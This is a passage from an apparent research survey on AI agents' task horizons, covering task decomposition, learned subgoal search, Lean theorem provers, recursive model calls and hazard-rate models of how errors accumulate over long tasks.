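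Taken literally, this contradicts premise 2, since finding a near-optimal division takes more work than doing the task. But an agent only needs a workable set of options, which it can reuse across similar tasks. If finding good options takes ten times as much work as solving one task, and having them saves 90% of the work on each similar task, then by the twelfth task the agent has saved more work than it spent finding them. Jinnai and colleagues show that choosing the best options for a whole range of tasks is also NP-hard, but the work of choosing good ones is easier to justify when it is spread over many tasks.

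*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of research on hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a related approach. An agent can look for options that would let it visit every situation sooner if it wandered at random, instead of options that speed up planning for a particular goal. Such options may be useful for goals the agent doesn't know about yet. Finding the best ones is also NP-hard, but an approximate method minimises an upper limit on the expected wandering time.

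Language models have another advantage, because they were trained on many accounts of how people divide up software projects, weddings and house moves. For familiar kinds of work, other people have already done the searching for a good way to split up the task. This makes premise 2 quite plausible for building an ordinary web shop, but less so for designing something like the Itanium processor, which surprised even experienced designers.

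### From search costs to growth

Now suppose that the amount of search an agent can afford doubles at regular intervals. With ten possible actions at each step, Knoblock's formulas give roughly these limits on the length of plan it can find:

| Search budget | No subgoals | One level of abstraction | As many levels as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 sequences | 4 steps | 9 steps | about 100 steps |
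| 10^7 sequences | 7 steps | 36 steps | about 100,000 steps |
| 10^10 sequences | 10 steps | 81 steps | about 100 million steps |

It takes about ten doublings of the budget to get from one row to the next. Without subgoals, each row adds three steps, so plan length grows linearly with time. With one level of abstraction, it grows roughly with the square of time, and with any fixed number of levels, it grows as some fixed power of time. Growth becomes exponential only if the number of levels keeps increasing with plan length. Bacchus and Yang point out that this is natural in the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk can have its own level, but harder in many other problems.

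The doubling-difficulty factor d shows how much dividing a task helps. The forecasters apply d to effective training compute, but here it applies to the search an agent needs. Without subgoals, going from 10 steps to 20 takes 10^10 times as much search, and going from 20 to 40 takes 10^20 times as much. The exponent doubles, so d is 2. One level of abstraction reduces d to about 1.4, and as many levels as needed reduce it to 1. If hopeless plans make the search grow with the square of the length, every doubling takes four times as much search. Growth is then half as fast, but d is still 1.

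None of these results brings d below 1. If the first doubling of a plan's length doubled the work needed to find it, and d stayed at 0.9, any number of doublings would multiply that work by no more than 2^10 in total. An agent that could do about a thousand times as much work as it can now could then find plans of any length.

Finding a plan can take this little computation if the plan has a short description. A few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, but carrying out the solution for 64 disks takes 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 585,000 years at a million moves per second. Not every long plan has a short description. In another paper, Bäckström and Jonsson proved limits on compressing long plans in general, although recursive instructions work well for some restricted kinds of problem.

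An agent has to carry out every step of its plan, so its action budget limits how long a plan it can complete. If the budget grows exponentially, the length of completed plans can't grow faster than that for long. Decomposition alone therefore can't produce lasting superexponential growth in the number of steps.

Horizons, however, measure human working time rather than steps. An agent may do a week of human work in one action, such as a command that updates a thousand files. If the human work per action doubled every year, horizons would double one extra time a year, which is faster growth but still exponential. Their growth would be superexponential only if the work per action itself grew faster than exponentially.

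The action budget may also depend on the task. The AI Futures Project's rule gives an agent computing power in proportion to the human labour it replaces. Under this rule, planning doesn't limit the agent's horizon if the computation it requires is proportional to the length of the task. If that computation instead grows with the square of the length, an agent that uses 1% of its budget for planning on a ten-hour task uses 10% on a 100-hour task and the entire budget on a 1,000-hour task.

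The theorems also do not establish how much training an agent needs before it can divide tasks well. Each doubling of the horizon might take less training than the last, as premise 4 suggests, even though a task twice as long always takes about twice as many actions.

Learning to divide plans well could in any case make horizons grow very fast for a while. Suppose an agent can find plans of only ten steps but can carry out 10,000. If it learns to divide its plans, their length can increase a thousandfold before reaching that limit. This might happen with a single new model or over several. If four models released at regular intervals increased the length by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total increase would be about a thousandfold, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The fifth model could then lengthen plans only by as much as the limit on steps had risen, but a chart of the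 first four would not show that the acceleration was about to end.

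## Experiments with learned subgoals

Researchers have used puzzles, simulated robots, mathematical proofs and long documents to test whether agents can learn to divide tasks well. Learned subgoals often help a great deal, but in some experiments a person or a perfect solver had already found the division, and in others a simpler method later worked just as well. Forecasts of accelerating horizons also depend on whether an agent that learned to divide short tasks can divide much longer ones, which few of these experiments test.

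### Searching over proposed subgoals

In *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to propose subgoals for puzzles, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. From the current position, a network called the subgoal generator proposes several positions about four steps closer to the solution. A low-level routine searches for moves that lead to each proposed position, and the program discards any it can't reach. Another network, the value function, estimates how far each remaining position is from the solution. The program picks the most promising one, and the generator makes new proposals from there.

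The generator learned from recorded solutions. For each position in a solution, its training target was the position a fixed number of steps later. This method needed solved examples, but nobody had to mark useful milestones in them. For the Rubik's Cube, the researchers scrambled a solved cube with 30 random moves and reversed the moves. For proofs of inequalities, a program started with a trivial statement, applied axioms at random, and reversed the steps.

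Many of the proposed subgoals were bad. On small Sokoban boards, just over 65% brought the player closer to the solution, 17% led further away, and another 5% made the puzzle unsolvable. In the other two domains, the low-level policy could reach only about half of the proposed states. The method still worked because the search could drop bad proposals and try others.

The benefit was larger for longer proofs. With a budget of 400 states, the success rates were:

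| Length of proof | Search over single steps | Search over subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 93% | 99% |
| 10 steps | 72% | 99% |
| 15 steps | 47% | 91% |

On the Rubik's Cube, search over subgoals solved nearly every puzzle and search over single steps solved fewer than 10%.

Subgoals further ahead shorten the search but are harder to predict and reach. The best distance was three steps for proofs and four for the Rubik's Cube. In Sokoban, performance kept improving up to ten steps because an exhaustive search could always fill the gaps, but that search soon required too much computation. *Fast and Precise* (2022) describes a successor, Adaptive Subgoal Search, which has several subgoal generators for different distances. It can take long steps where the puzzle is easy and short ones where it is hard, with single moves as a last resort.

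### When the advantage disappears

Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, pointed out that some earlier comparisons had counted only the subgoals a program considered, not the states it visited between them. In their own experiments, they counted every state and gave all methods the same value function. When all the training solutions came from a single source, single-step search did about as well as subgoal search on the Rubik's Cube and a sliding-tile puzzle. Some of these solutions were more than 200 steps long, so length alone doesn't make subgoals useful.

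Subgoals helped when it was hard to judge progress. Zawalski and colleagues trained the value function on solutions from a mixture of solvers, some much more roundabout than others, which made its estimates inconsistent. Single-step search then did much worse, while subgoal search did almost as well as before. Errors in the estimates can hide the progress made in one step, but they matter less over many steps because the total progress is larger. In a mathematical model with very noisy estimates, the researchers calculated that search with eight-step subgoals makes seven times as much progress per action as single-step search.

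Subgoals also helped when there were many possible actions. Giving the program 100 copies of every Rubik's Cube move cut the success rates of single-step methods to below 35% but barely affected subgoal search. In Sokoban, the adaptive method ran into dead ends about half as often as simple single-step search. Long projects probably share these difficulties, since progress is hard to judge, there are many possible next steps, and some early decisions are very hard to undo. Subgoals may therefore matter more in real work than in a puzzle with clean training data.

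A hierarchy can also help an agent learn even if the trained agent doesn't need it. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied simulated four-legged robots navigating mazes and pushing blocks. In the hierarchical agents, a high-level policy chose a nearby destination every ten steps, and a low-level policy moved the joints. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

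The researchers then trained a non-hierarchical agent on the experience a hierarchical one had collected. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps. Most of the benefit of hierarchy had come from exploration, since a robot that heads for a random point sees more of the maze than one that moves its joints at random. Agents without a hierarchy became competitive when they used simpler exploration methods based on the same idea.

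This is a limited success for learned decomposition, partly because the researchers decided in advance that the subgoals would be map coordinates. Better exploration could still lengthen horizons, because it reduces the training an agent needs to learn a long task.

### What a growing gap means

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares hierarchical and flat planners with similar numbers of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. Each planner uses a network that predicts the effects of its actions. When the task was to push an object into place, the hierarchical planner succeeded 78% of the time at a distance of 50 from the goal, while the flat planner succeeded 35% of the time. At a distance of 75, the figures were 61% and 15%. In a maze, the hierarchical planner's lead grew from 13 percentage points for nearer goals to 24 for more distant ones.

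Extra parameters did not help the flat planners. One with fewer than half as many did better on the pushing task, at 55% and 17%. Planners with the same number of parameters can still use different amounts of computation during planning, so part of the hierarchy's lead could come from using more.

A one-time increase in an agent's horizon can raise its success rate more on long tasks than on short ones, so a gain that increases with task length is not evidence of acceleration. Suppose a better method of dividing tasks raises an agent's 50% horizon from one hour to four and leaves the shape of METR's curve unchanged. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the agent's success rate rises from about 88% to 96% on six-minute tasks and from about 35% to 65% on two-hour tasks. Results at two or three task lengths are too few to show whether the method multiplies the horizon by a fixed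 amount or by one that keeps growing.

### Proofs divided into lemmas

Proving theorems is closer to real intellectual work than solving puzzles is. The provers discussed here write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A prover can write the main argument first, with placeholders for the proofs of the lemmas. Lean then checks that the theorem follows from the lemmas.

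Integration is therefore settled before the prover proves any lemma. The system in *Turing Agent* (2026) accepts a division only after it passes this check. Most other kinds of work have no check this strong. For example, programmers can agree on interfaces in advance, but they can't be certain that three unwritten modules will work together.

A division can pass the check and still not help, because the lemmas may be false or as hard to prove as the theorem. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to review whether the proposed lemmas are relevant and make the problem easier. Without this filter, the prover could keep dividing a theorem without getting closer to a proof.

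Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, created training data by dividing theorems into lemmas. A large general-purpose model wrote the lemmas, and a much smaller prover tried to prove them. The researchers selected theorems that the small prover couldn't prove whole but whose lemmas it could all prove. They combined the lemma proofs into complete proofs and used hundreds of these to start training a single model that writes whole proofs. Early in the next stage of training, they penalised the model for leaving out lemmas from its own plan, which made its proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems.

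The largest version solved 88.9% of MiniF2F, a set of mostly high-school competition problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It solved only 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a hard undergraduate competition.

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps dividing a problem while solving it. When the system can't prove a lemma, it divides that lemma again, up to five levels deep. On MiniF2F it solved 75% of problems with no division, 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three. Much of the first increase could come from extra computation, since the version without division got only four attempts per problem. A third level could add little on this benchmark because two levels already solved nearly every problem.

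The results on PutnamBench, the harder benchmark, are more informative. Hilbert solved 70% of the problems when Gemini 2.5 Pro divided them. When a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided them, it solved 13.3%, about the same as its specialised prover solved alone when allowed to correct itself. On MiniF2F, however, the weaker model raised the success rate from 75% to 91%.

The procedure for dividing problems was the same throughout, so knowing it was not enough to solve the harder ones. Finding the right lemmas probably takes knowledge of the mathematics involved. This supports the critics of premise 4, who doubt that one general skill of dividing tasks works at every scale. However, the evidence is ambiguous because the same model also wrote short proofs and corrected errors, and it may have failed at those steps instead.

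Finding a good division can also take several tries. In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a plan of all the lemmas and how they depend on each other. If some proofs fail, the model can revise the whole plan, for example by dropping a false lemma or splitting a hard one. The first plan was enough for 200 of PutnamBench's 672 problems. After up to 16 revisions the total was 508, so about three in five of the solved problems needed at least one revision. Each doubling of the number of revisions added roughly the same number of solved problems.

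When agents write very long proofs, people have often already supplied the main ideas. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that translates published mathematics into Lean, where one theorem can take tens of thousands of lines. An agent usually can't do this reliably in a single run, so one agent tries to prove each statement, another splits those that are too hard, and the system keeps a permanent record of what is finished. This is good evidence that agents can make progress on very long jobs by dividing them. But the argument, which might take a mathematician a year to find, was already in the published proof.

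### Stronger models without the hierarchy

Some of these hierarchies soon had much simpler rivals. For *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages, updates its notes and tries again, up to 50 times. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run per problem, compared with 55.9% for Hilbert. It used 4.2 million tokens per problem, while Hilbert used 1,880 million.

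The stronger model accounts for some of this. In the minimal agent, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, which often tried to use outdated parts of Lean's library. But on a sample of 100 problems, several leading models proved only about 5% when given 20 separate attempts without feedback. Learning from errors made the largest difference, and keeping notes made the second largest.

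*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter model that writes complete proofs and starts over after each failure. It solved 86.1% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, compared with 82.4% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose training had relied on subgoals. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in 128 direct attempts at each, but it solved all 12 as part of LEAP, which keeps an explicit graph of lemmas. The general coding agent described in *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) also solved all 12, working strictly in sequence and without such a graph.

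These simpler agents may still divide their work. Requena and colleagues removed the software that controlled when and how the model divided a proof, but they let the model leave placeholders and fill them in on later attempts, so it could still work on one part at a time.

Decomposition therefore looks more like something general models pick up as they improve than a separate skill that agents lack. METR's measured horizons already include whatever today's models have learned about dividing tasks, so a forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a boost for learning to decompose may count the same improvement twice. Faster growth would require agents to improve at dividing tasks more quickly than they have so far.

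It is too early to call hierarchies obsolete, though. Goedel-Architect, which runs on a much cheaper model than the minimal agent, solved 75.6% of PutnamBench at about 44 cents per problem, compared with $12.60 for the minimal agent. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its proof plan. It proved 10 of 23 theorems from PhD qualifying exams, compared with eight for the best published open-source system. On a sample of four theorems, it proved all four with a mid-sized Claude model but only the two short ones with a small model. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the parable of the watchmakers, in that a stronger model needs to divide only longer tasks.

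Researchers have also trained language models to plan for other models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes Plan-and-Act, in which one model plans and another carries out the plan on websites. Its developers took action sequences known to be correct, added plans that could have produced them, and trained the planner on the annotated sequences. This recovered much of the performance that agents lose on long web tasks, but the plans were added in hindsight, when the correct actions were already known.

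Chen and colleagues caution that dividing a task more aggressively doesn't always help, because the instructions for a step may no longer fit what the agent finds when it reaches that step. They also think it is still unclear how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the model rather than the software around it.

### Models that call themselves

A language model can also hand parts of a task to copies of itself. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the model writes code to examine a long input instead of reading it directly, and calls a model on selected pieces. With this method, models could handle inputs of more than 10 million tokens, often much better than with other approaches and at a similar cost.

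These experiments used a single level of calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeats them with two other models and adds a second level. One level helped greatly on complex tasks but hurt on simple lookups. Two levels made performance much worse, because the models made redundant calls, used far more tokens and stopped following the required format. If every extra level multiplied the horizon, as in the formula H = h · b^L, a second level should have extended what the models could do. However, the models had little reason to be good at using a second level, and training might change the result.

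How the model divides its input also matters. *TreeAgent* (2026) compares splitting long structured files along their own hierarchy with splitting them without regard to it. Following the hierarchy gave better answers for nearly the same number of input tokens, with 4% to 8% more calls to the model. The people who organised the files had supplied this division.

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that any computation can be divided into recursive calls that each need exponentially less context than a single unbroken chain of reasoning would. If the number of levels is fixed, however, a recursive model can do no more than one that regularly summarises its work and deletes the rest. The full benefit may take an enormous number of levels, and the model still has to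 perform the whole computation. In principle, then, recursion removes context as a hard limit on task length, but computation and reliability still limit it.

### Tasks longer than those in training

Yang and colleagues also ran one of the most direct tests of whether a learned skill of dividing carries over to longer tasks. They trained three small models to decide whether a player could force a win in Go on a four-by-four board. An exact solver supplied the search, including every division into smaller questions. The recursive model handled each of those questions in a separate context, another model wrote out the whole search in one sequence, and a third could replace earlier reasoning with summaries. The models had the same size and the same amount of training, and the researchers counted a success only if a model reproduced the solver's entire search:

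| Model | Searches of familiar length | Longer searches |
|---|---|---|
| One long sequence | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| One sequence with summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% |
| Recursive calls | 91.8% | 38.5% |

The recursive model clearly did best on the longer searches, but this may only mean that it makes fewer mistakes per step. If each model has a constant chance of error at every step, the recursive model's fall from 91.8% to 38.5% implies that the longer searches had about 11 times as many steps. With the same increase in steps, the model with one long sequence should fall to about 3% and the one with summaries to about 2%. They actually scored 1.0% and 5.6%, which is not far off. This calculation is crude because searches vary in length, but it means we can explain the results without assuming that the recursive model's skill holds up unusually well on longer tasks.

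In another experiment, the researchers trained a language model on logic puzzles in which it had to decide whether any assignment of true and false would satisfy a list of conditions. The model tried one value for a variable, called itself to solve the simplified puzzle, and tried the opposite value if that failed. After training on easy and medium puzzles, it got 98% of the easy ones and 95% of the medium ones right. On hard puzzles, which had more conditions and did not appear in training, it got 64%. Random guessing gives 50%, so if the model guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out about 90% of the medium puzzles but only 28% of the hard ones. Much larger models without this training scored close to 50% on the hard puzzles, so some of the skill transferred.

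The work on subgoal search suggests the same conclusion. Czechowski and colleagues found that a system trained on ten-step proofs also did well on longer ones, though they suspected that search in general, rather than subgoals, was responsible. Zawalski and colleagues tested Sokoban programs on unfamiliar layouts and on much harder boards. Subgoal methods did better than single-step search, and their lead was larger when the boards were less familiar. But a version with subgoals twice as far ahead collapsed on unfamiliar boards, even though it had beaten single-step search on familiar ones. If the same skill worked at every scale, as premise 4 says, setting subgoals further ahead should not have made the program so sensitive to unfamiliar boards.

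Partial transfer could still make horizons grow quickly. Ren and colleagues trained their model on long proofs that a weaker prover could complete only in pieces. An agent could repeat a similar process, completing longer tasks by dividing them, training on the successes until it could do such tasks whole, and then dividing still longer ones.

If the agent could always divide tasks twice as long as those it had trained on, each round of training would double its horizon. For growth to be superexponential, that factor would have to increase from round to round, or the rounds would have to get shorter. Rounds seem more likely to get longer, because attempts at longer tasks take more computation. The agent would also need a reliable way to tell which attempts had succeeded. Lean can check proofs, but nothing comparable exists for a year-long software project whose requirements keep changing.

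## How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent that divides a year-long project well still has to carry out every part correctly. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the project, the agent gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar reasoning to argue that language models, which write one token at a time, were doomed.

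This objection is to premise 3, that errors in the parts do not ruin the whole. How much errors limit task horizons depends on whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task, and on how quickly that risk shrinks from one model to the next.

### A constant risk of failure

Statisticians describe this kind of risk with a hazard rate, which here means the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length, given that the agent has not yet failed. The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate stays the same throughout a task. Toby Ord showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this assumption explains METR's early results reasonably well.

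Let λ be the hazard rate per hour of human working time. The agent gets through a short stretch of Δt hours with probability 1 − λΔt. Multiplying these probabilities together over a task of t hours gives

success = exp(−λt)

Success is 50% when λt equals ln 2 and 80% when λt equals ln 1.25, so

50% horizon = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ

80% horizon = ln 1.25 / λ ≈ 0.22 / λ

The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon for any hazard rate λ. If λ is 0.05 per hour, the 50% horizon is about 14 hours, the 80% horizon is about four and a half hours, and the 99% horizon is only 12 minutes.

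The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's constant-hazard curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard makes them only about three times shorter. People also did better on long tasks than the curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average may mix people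 of different ability.

In this model, dividing a task does not change its chance of success. A 60-minute task has the same chance as six ten-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks. Under the formula H = h · b^L, splitting a task into ten parts extended an agent's horizon from eight hours to 80. But with a constant hazard and no repair, the agent would complete all ten eight-hour parts only about once in a thousand attempts.

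### How falling error rates lengthen horizons

Halving the hazard rate λ doubles the time horizon at any success rate, whether 50%, 80% or 99%. If λ halves every four months, horizons double every four months. An exponentially falling hazard rate therefore makes horizons grow exponentially, not superexponentially.

The same calculation works in steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s, when each step succeeds with probability p and any error is fatal, as

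H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% horizon, this requires the following accuracies:

| Horizon | Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 93.3% | |
| 20 steps | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| 40 steps | 98.3% | 1.7 points |
| 80 steps | 99.1% | 0.9 points |
| 160 steps | 99.6% | 0.4 points |

Each doubling of the task horizon takes about half as many percentage points of per-step accuracy as the last. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress appear to slow while horizons keep growing exponentially.

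If accuracy instead rose by one percentage point every month, horizons would grow superexponentially. Starting from 90%, the error rate would halve after five months, halve again after two and a half more, and reach zero after ten months in total. The doubling-difficulty factor d would be about 0.5.

This is close to the forecasters' argument that people have finitely many skills. In *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (2026), Oliver Sourbut interprets the hazard rate as the share of subtasks in a field that an agent can't yet do. Suppose a field has 1,000 kinds of subtask, all equally common, and an agent has 100 left to learn. If it learns ten a month, it will have learned them all after ten months, and its horizon becomes unbounded.

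Sourbut guesses that agents master a kind of subtask by seeing enough similar examples, and that the hazard rate falls as a power law in the amount of relevant data. The subtasks an agent still can't do are presumably rare in its training data, so learning each one takes more data. On this account, exponential growth in horizons comes from exponential growth in data, and Sourbut expects horizon growth to slow when developers can no longer increase their data and computing power so quickly.

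*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule from published scaling laws for language models. If a task needs many correct tokens in a row, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The factor is the same for every halving, so d is exactly 1.

But the figure of 90 can't describe recent agents, because at METR's doubling time of 131 days, training compute would have to grow nearly 300,000-fold a year. Better algorithms and reinforcement learning must account for most of the improvement, and nobody has shown that their effects follow the same power law. Still, the calculation shows that steady progress on a scaling law gives no reason to expect d below 1.

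### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the risk per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell over later turns, so the drop was not just earlier mistakes being counted again.

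To find the cause, the researchers varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate models were at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

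Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They also completed far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. Because most leading agents now reason this way, the problem may matter less than it did, though it also appeared in more realistic agent tests.

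Removing the earlier turns from view helped the models that did have this problem. Decomposition would reduce errors by itself in this case, because an agent that starts each part with a clean record doesn't carry over its old mistakes.

### When a horizon has no limit

If the hazard rate changes along a task, success depends on the total hazard up to length t, written Λ(t):

success = exp(−Λ(t))

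The 50% horizon is unbounded only if the total hazard over unlimited length stays below ln 2, or about 0.69. For an unbounded 80% horizon the limit is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. (If the total came to exactly ln 2, success would sink towards 50% without ever getting there.)

An agent could meet this condition as follows:

| Stretch of the task | Hazard in this stretch | Average hazard per hour | Success by the end |
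|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 hours | 0.3 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Next 90 hours | 0.15 | 0.0017 | 64% |
| Next 900 hours | 0.075 | 0.00008 | 59% |
| Everything after that, halving with each tenfold increase | 0.075 | falling towards zero | 55% |

The chance that an agent ruins the task in a given hour has to fall roughly 20-fold whenever the task becomes ten times longer. By the second year of a project, that chance would have to be close to zero.

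In an exchange with Hilton, a researcher at the AI safety organisation ARC, a forecaster from the AI Futures Project granted that small error rates argue against an infinite horizon, but found it "pretty crazy" that an AI at the limits of intelligence would succeed only 0.00001% of the time at some task length. If the hazard is constant, success falls to that rate at only 23 times the 50% horizon, so an AI that completes half of all million-year tasks would almost never complete one of 23 million years. Someone who finds this absurd has to believe that the hazard falls a great deal as tasks get longer.

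A hazard that merely falls is not enough for an unbounded horizon. Survival researchers often use the Weibull curve, which adds a second number, κ, for the shape of the risk:

success = exp(−θt^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. It falls along the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. For any κ above zero, the total θt^κ still grows without limit, so the 50% horizon is finite:

50% horizon = (ln 2 / θ)^(1/κ)

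Halving θ multiplies this horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is about 3.2 when κ is 0.6, compared with 2 when κ is 1. This factor is the same at every halving, so if θ halves at regular intervals, the horizon still grows exponentially, but faster.

A hazard that falls more steeply can make growth superexponential while every horizon remains finite. Suppose the hazard after t hours is a / (1 + t). The 50% horizon is then 2^(1/a) − 1 hours, which is 31 hours if a is 0.2, 1,023 hours if a is 0.1, and about a million hours if a is 0.05. Each halving of a multiplies the horizon by more than the one before.

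If agents were improving in this way, their success curves would also become flatter, and METR's slope β would roughly halve each time a halved. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Hilton calculated the slopes for 14 models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They lie between 0.71 and 1.13 and do not fall steadily, so these models improved mainly by shifting the curve towards longer tasks.

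### Whether the risk falls along a task

The shape of the hazard also determines whether dividing a task helps. Suppose an agent splits a task into b equal parts and begins each as if it were a new task, and that joining the parts costs nothing. The total hazard is b · θ(t/b)^κ, which multiplies the horizon by b^((κ − 1)/κ). The table compares several shapes:

| κ | Success at a tenth of the 50% horizon | Success at ten times the 50% horizon | Effect of halving θ on the horizon | Effect of dividing into ten parts |
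|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | practically 0% | 1.4 times longer | 3.2 times longer |
| 1 | 93% | 0.1% | 2 times longer | none |
| 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 3.2 times longer | 4.6 times shorter |
| 0.37 | 74% | 20% | 6.5 times longer | 50 times shorter |

Dividing a task helps when the hazard rises as the agent works, because each new part returns the agent to the safe early stretch. If the hazard falls instead, division hurts, because the early stretch is the dangerous one. For example, if agents mostly fail by misunderstanding what the client wants, dividing the job into ten parts gives them ten chances to make that mistake.

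In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found κ below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. This persuaded Ord, who dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate the next month in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He estimated κ at around 0.6 for the models and about 0.37 for people, so people would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

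Ord also noticed that κ hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard at every length, which means a smaller θ in the Weibull formula. If that continues, a falling hazard makes horizons grow faster but is no reason to expect growth to accelerate. The fits are uncertain at very high success rates, since METR's curve describes the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

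However, a falling hazard curve doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per hour, and the rest are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01. The agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 46% of ten-hour tasks and 41% of twenty-hour tasks. The hazard estimated from these averages falls from 0.23 per hour in the first hour to 0.01 between the tenth and twentieth hours, even though the hazard within each task is constant. The estimate falls because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so almost all the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

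Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that any METR-style curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. If difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, the fitted κ is a lower limit on the κ within a task. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazards, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than the value Ord had found persuasive.

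Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish failures due to chance from tasks the agent can't do. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts at tasks of a given length. If success is a matter of luck on every task, it should succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them. If it can reliably do half the tasks and none of the others, it should succeed twice in a row on half of them. Zhao notes that on METR's tasks, an agent's attempts at the same task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

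Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, and found no evidence of falling hazards in METR's data. An analysis that compared only attempts made at different times pointed to rising hazards for all five leading models in METR's older results, and for three of the five it could cover in the newer results. Those findings depend on several assumptions, including some about how METR scheduled its tests. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the leading models in the newer results clearly had a rising hazard.

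Why the curve falls as it does may not matter for forecasts of METR's own measure, because the horizon comes from the average over all tasks, but it matters a great deal for decomposition. If the risk of failure only appears to decline during a task because the data mix easy and hard tasks, dividing a task does not return the agent to a higher risk at the start of each part, and the last two rows of the table's final column don't apply.

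### The same steps inside a longer task

Even repeated attempts can't show how risk changes within a task, because the final result doesn't record when the agent went wrong. To estimate a hazard from such data, researchers have to assume that the first eight hours of a 16-hour task are as hard as an eight-hour task. Zhao proved that if end-of-task results are compatible with this assumption, researchers can't use those results alone to show that it is false.

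Zhao therefore tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments, whose design and main tests were fixed in advance. The task was a chain of small calculations. The model started with one digit, multiplied it by the first number in one list, added the first number in another, and then did the same to the result using the next number in each list. Some versions had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more.

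In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task was 24 steps long, but in only 573 when it was 48 steps long. Accuracy on the shared steps was also lower in the longer version in the other three experiments. The gap was about 10 to 16 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, and with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, it was 32 points for the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

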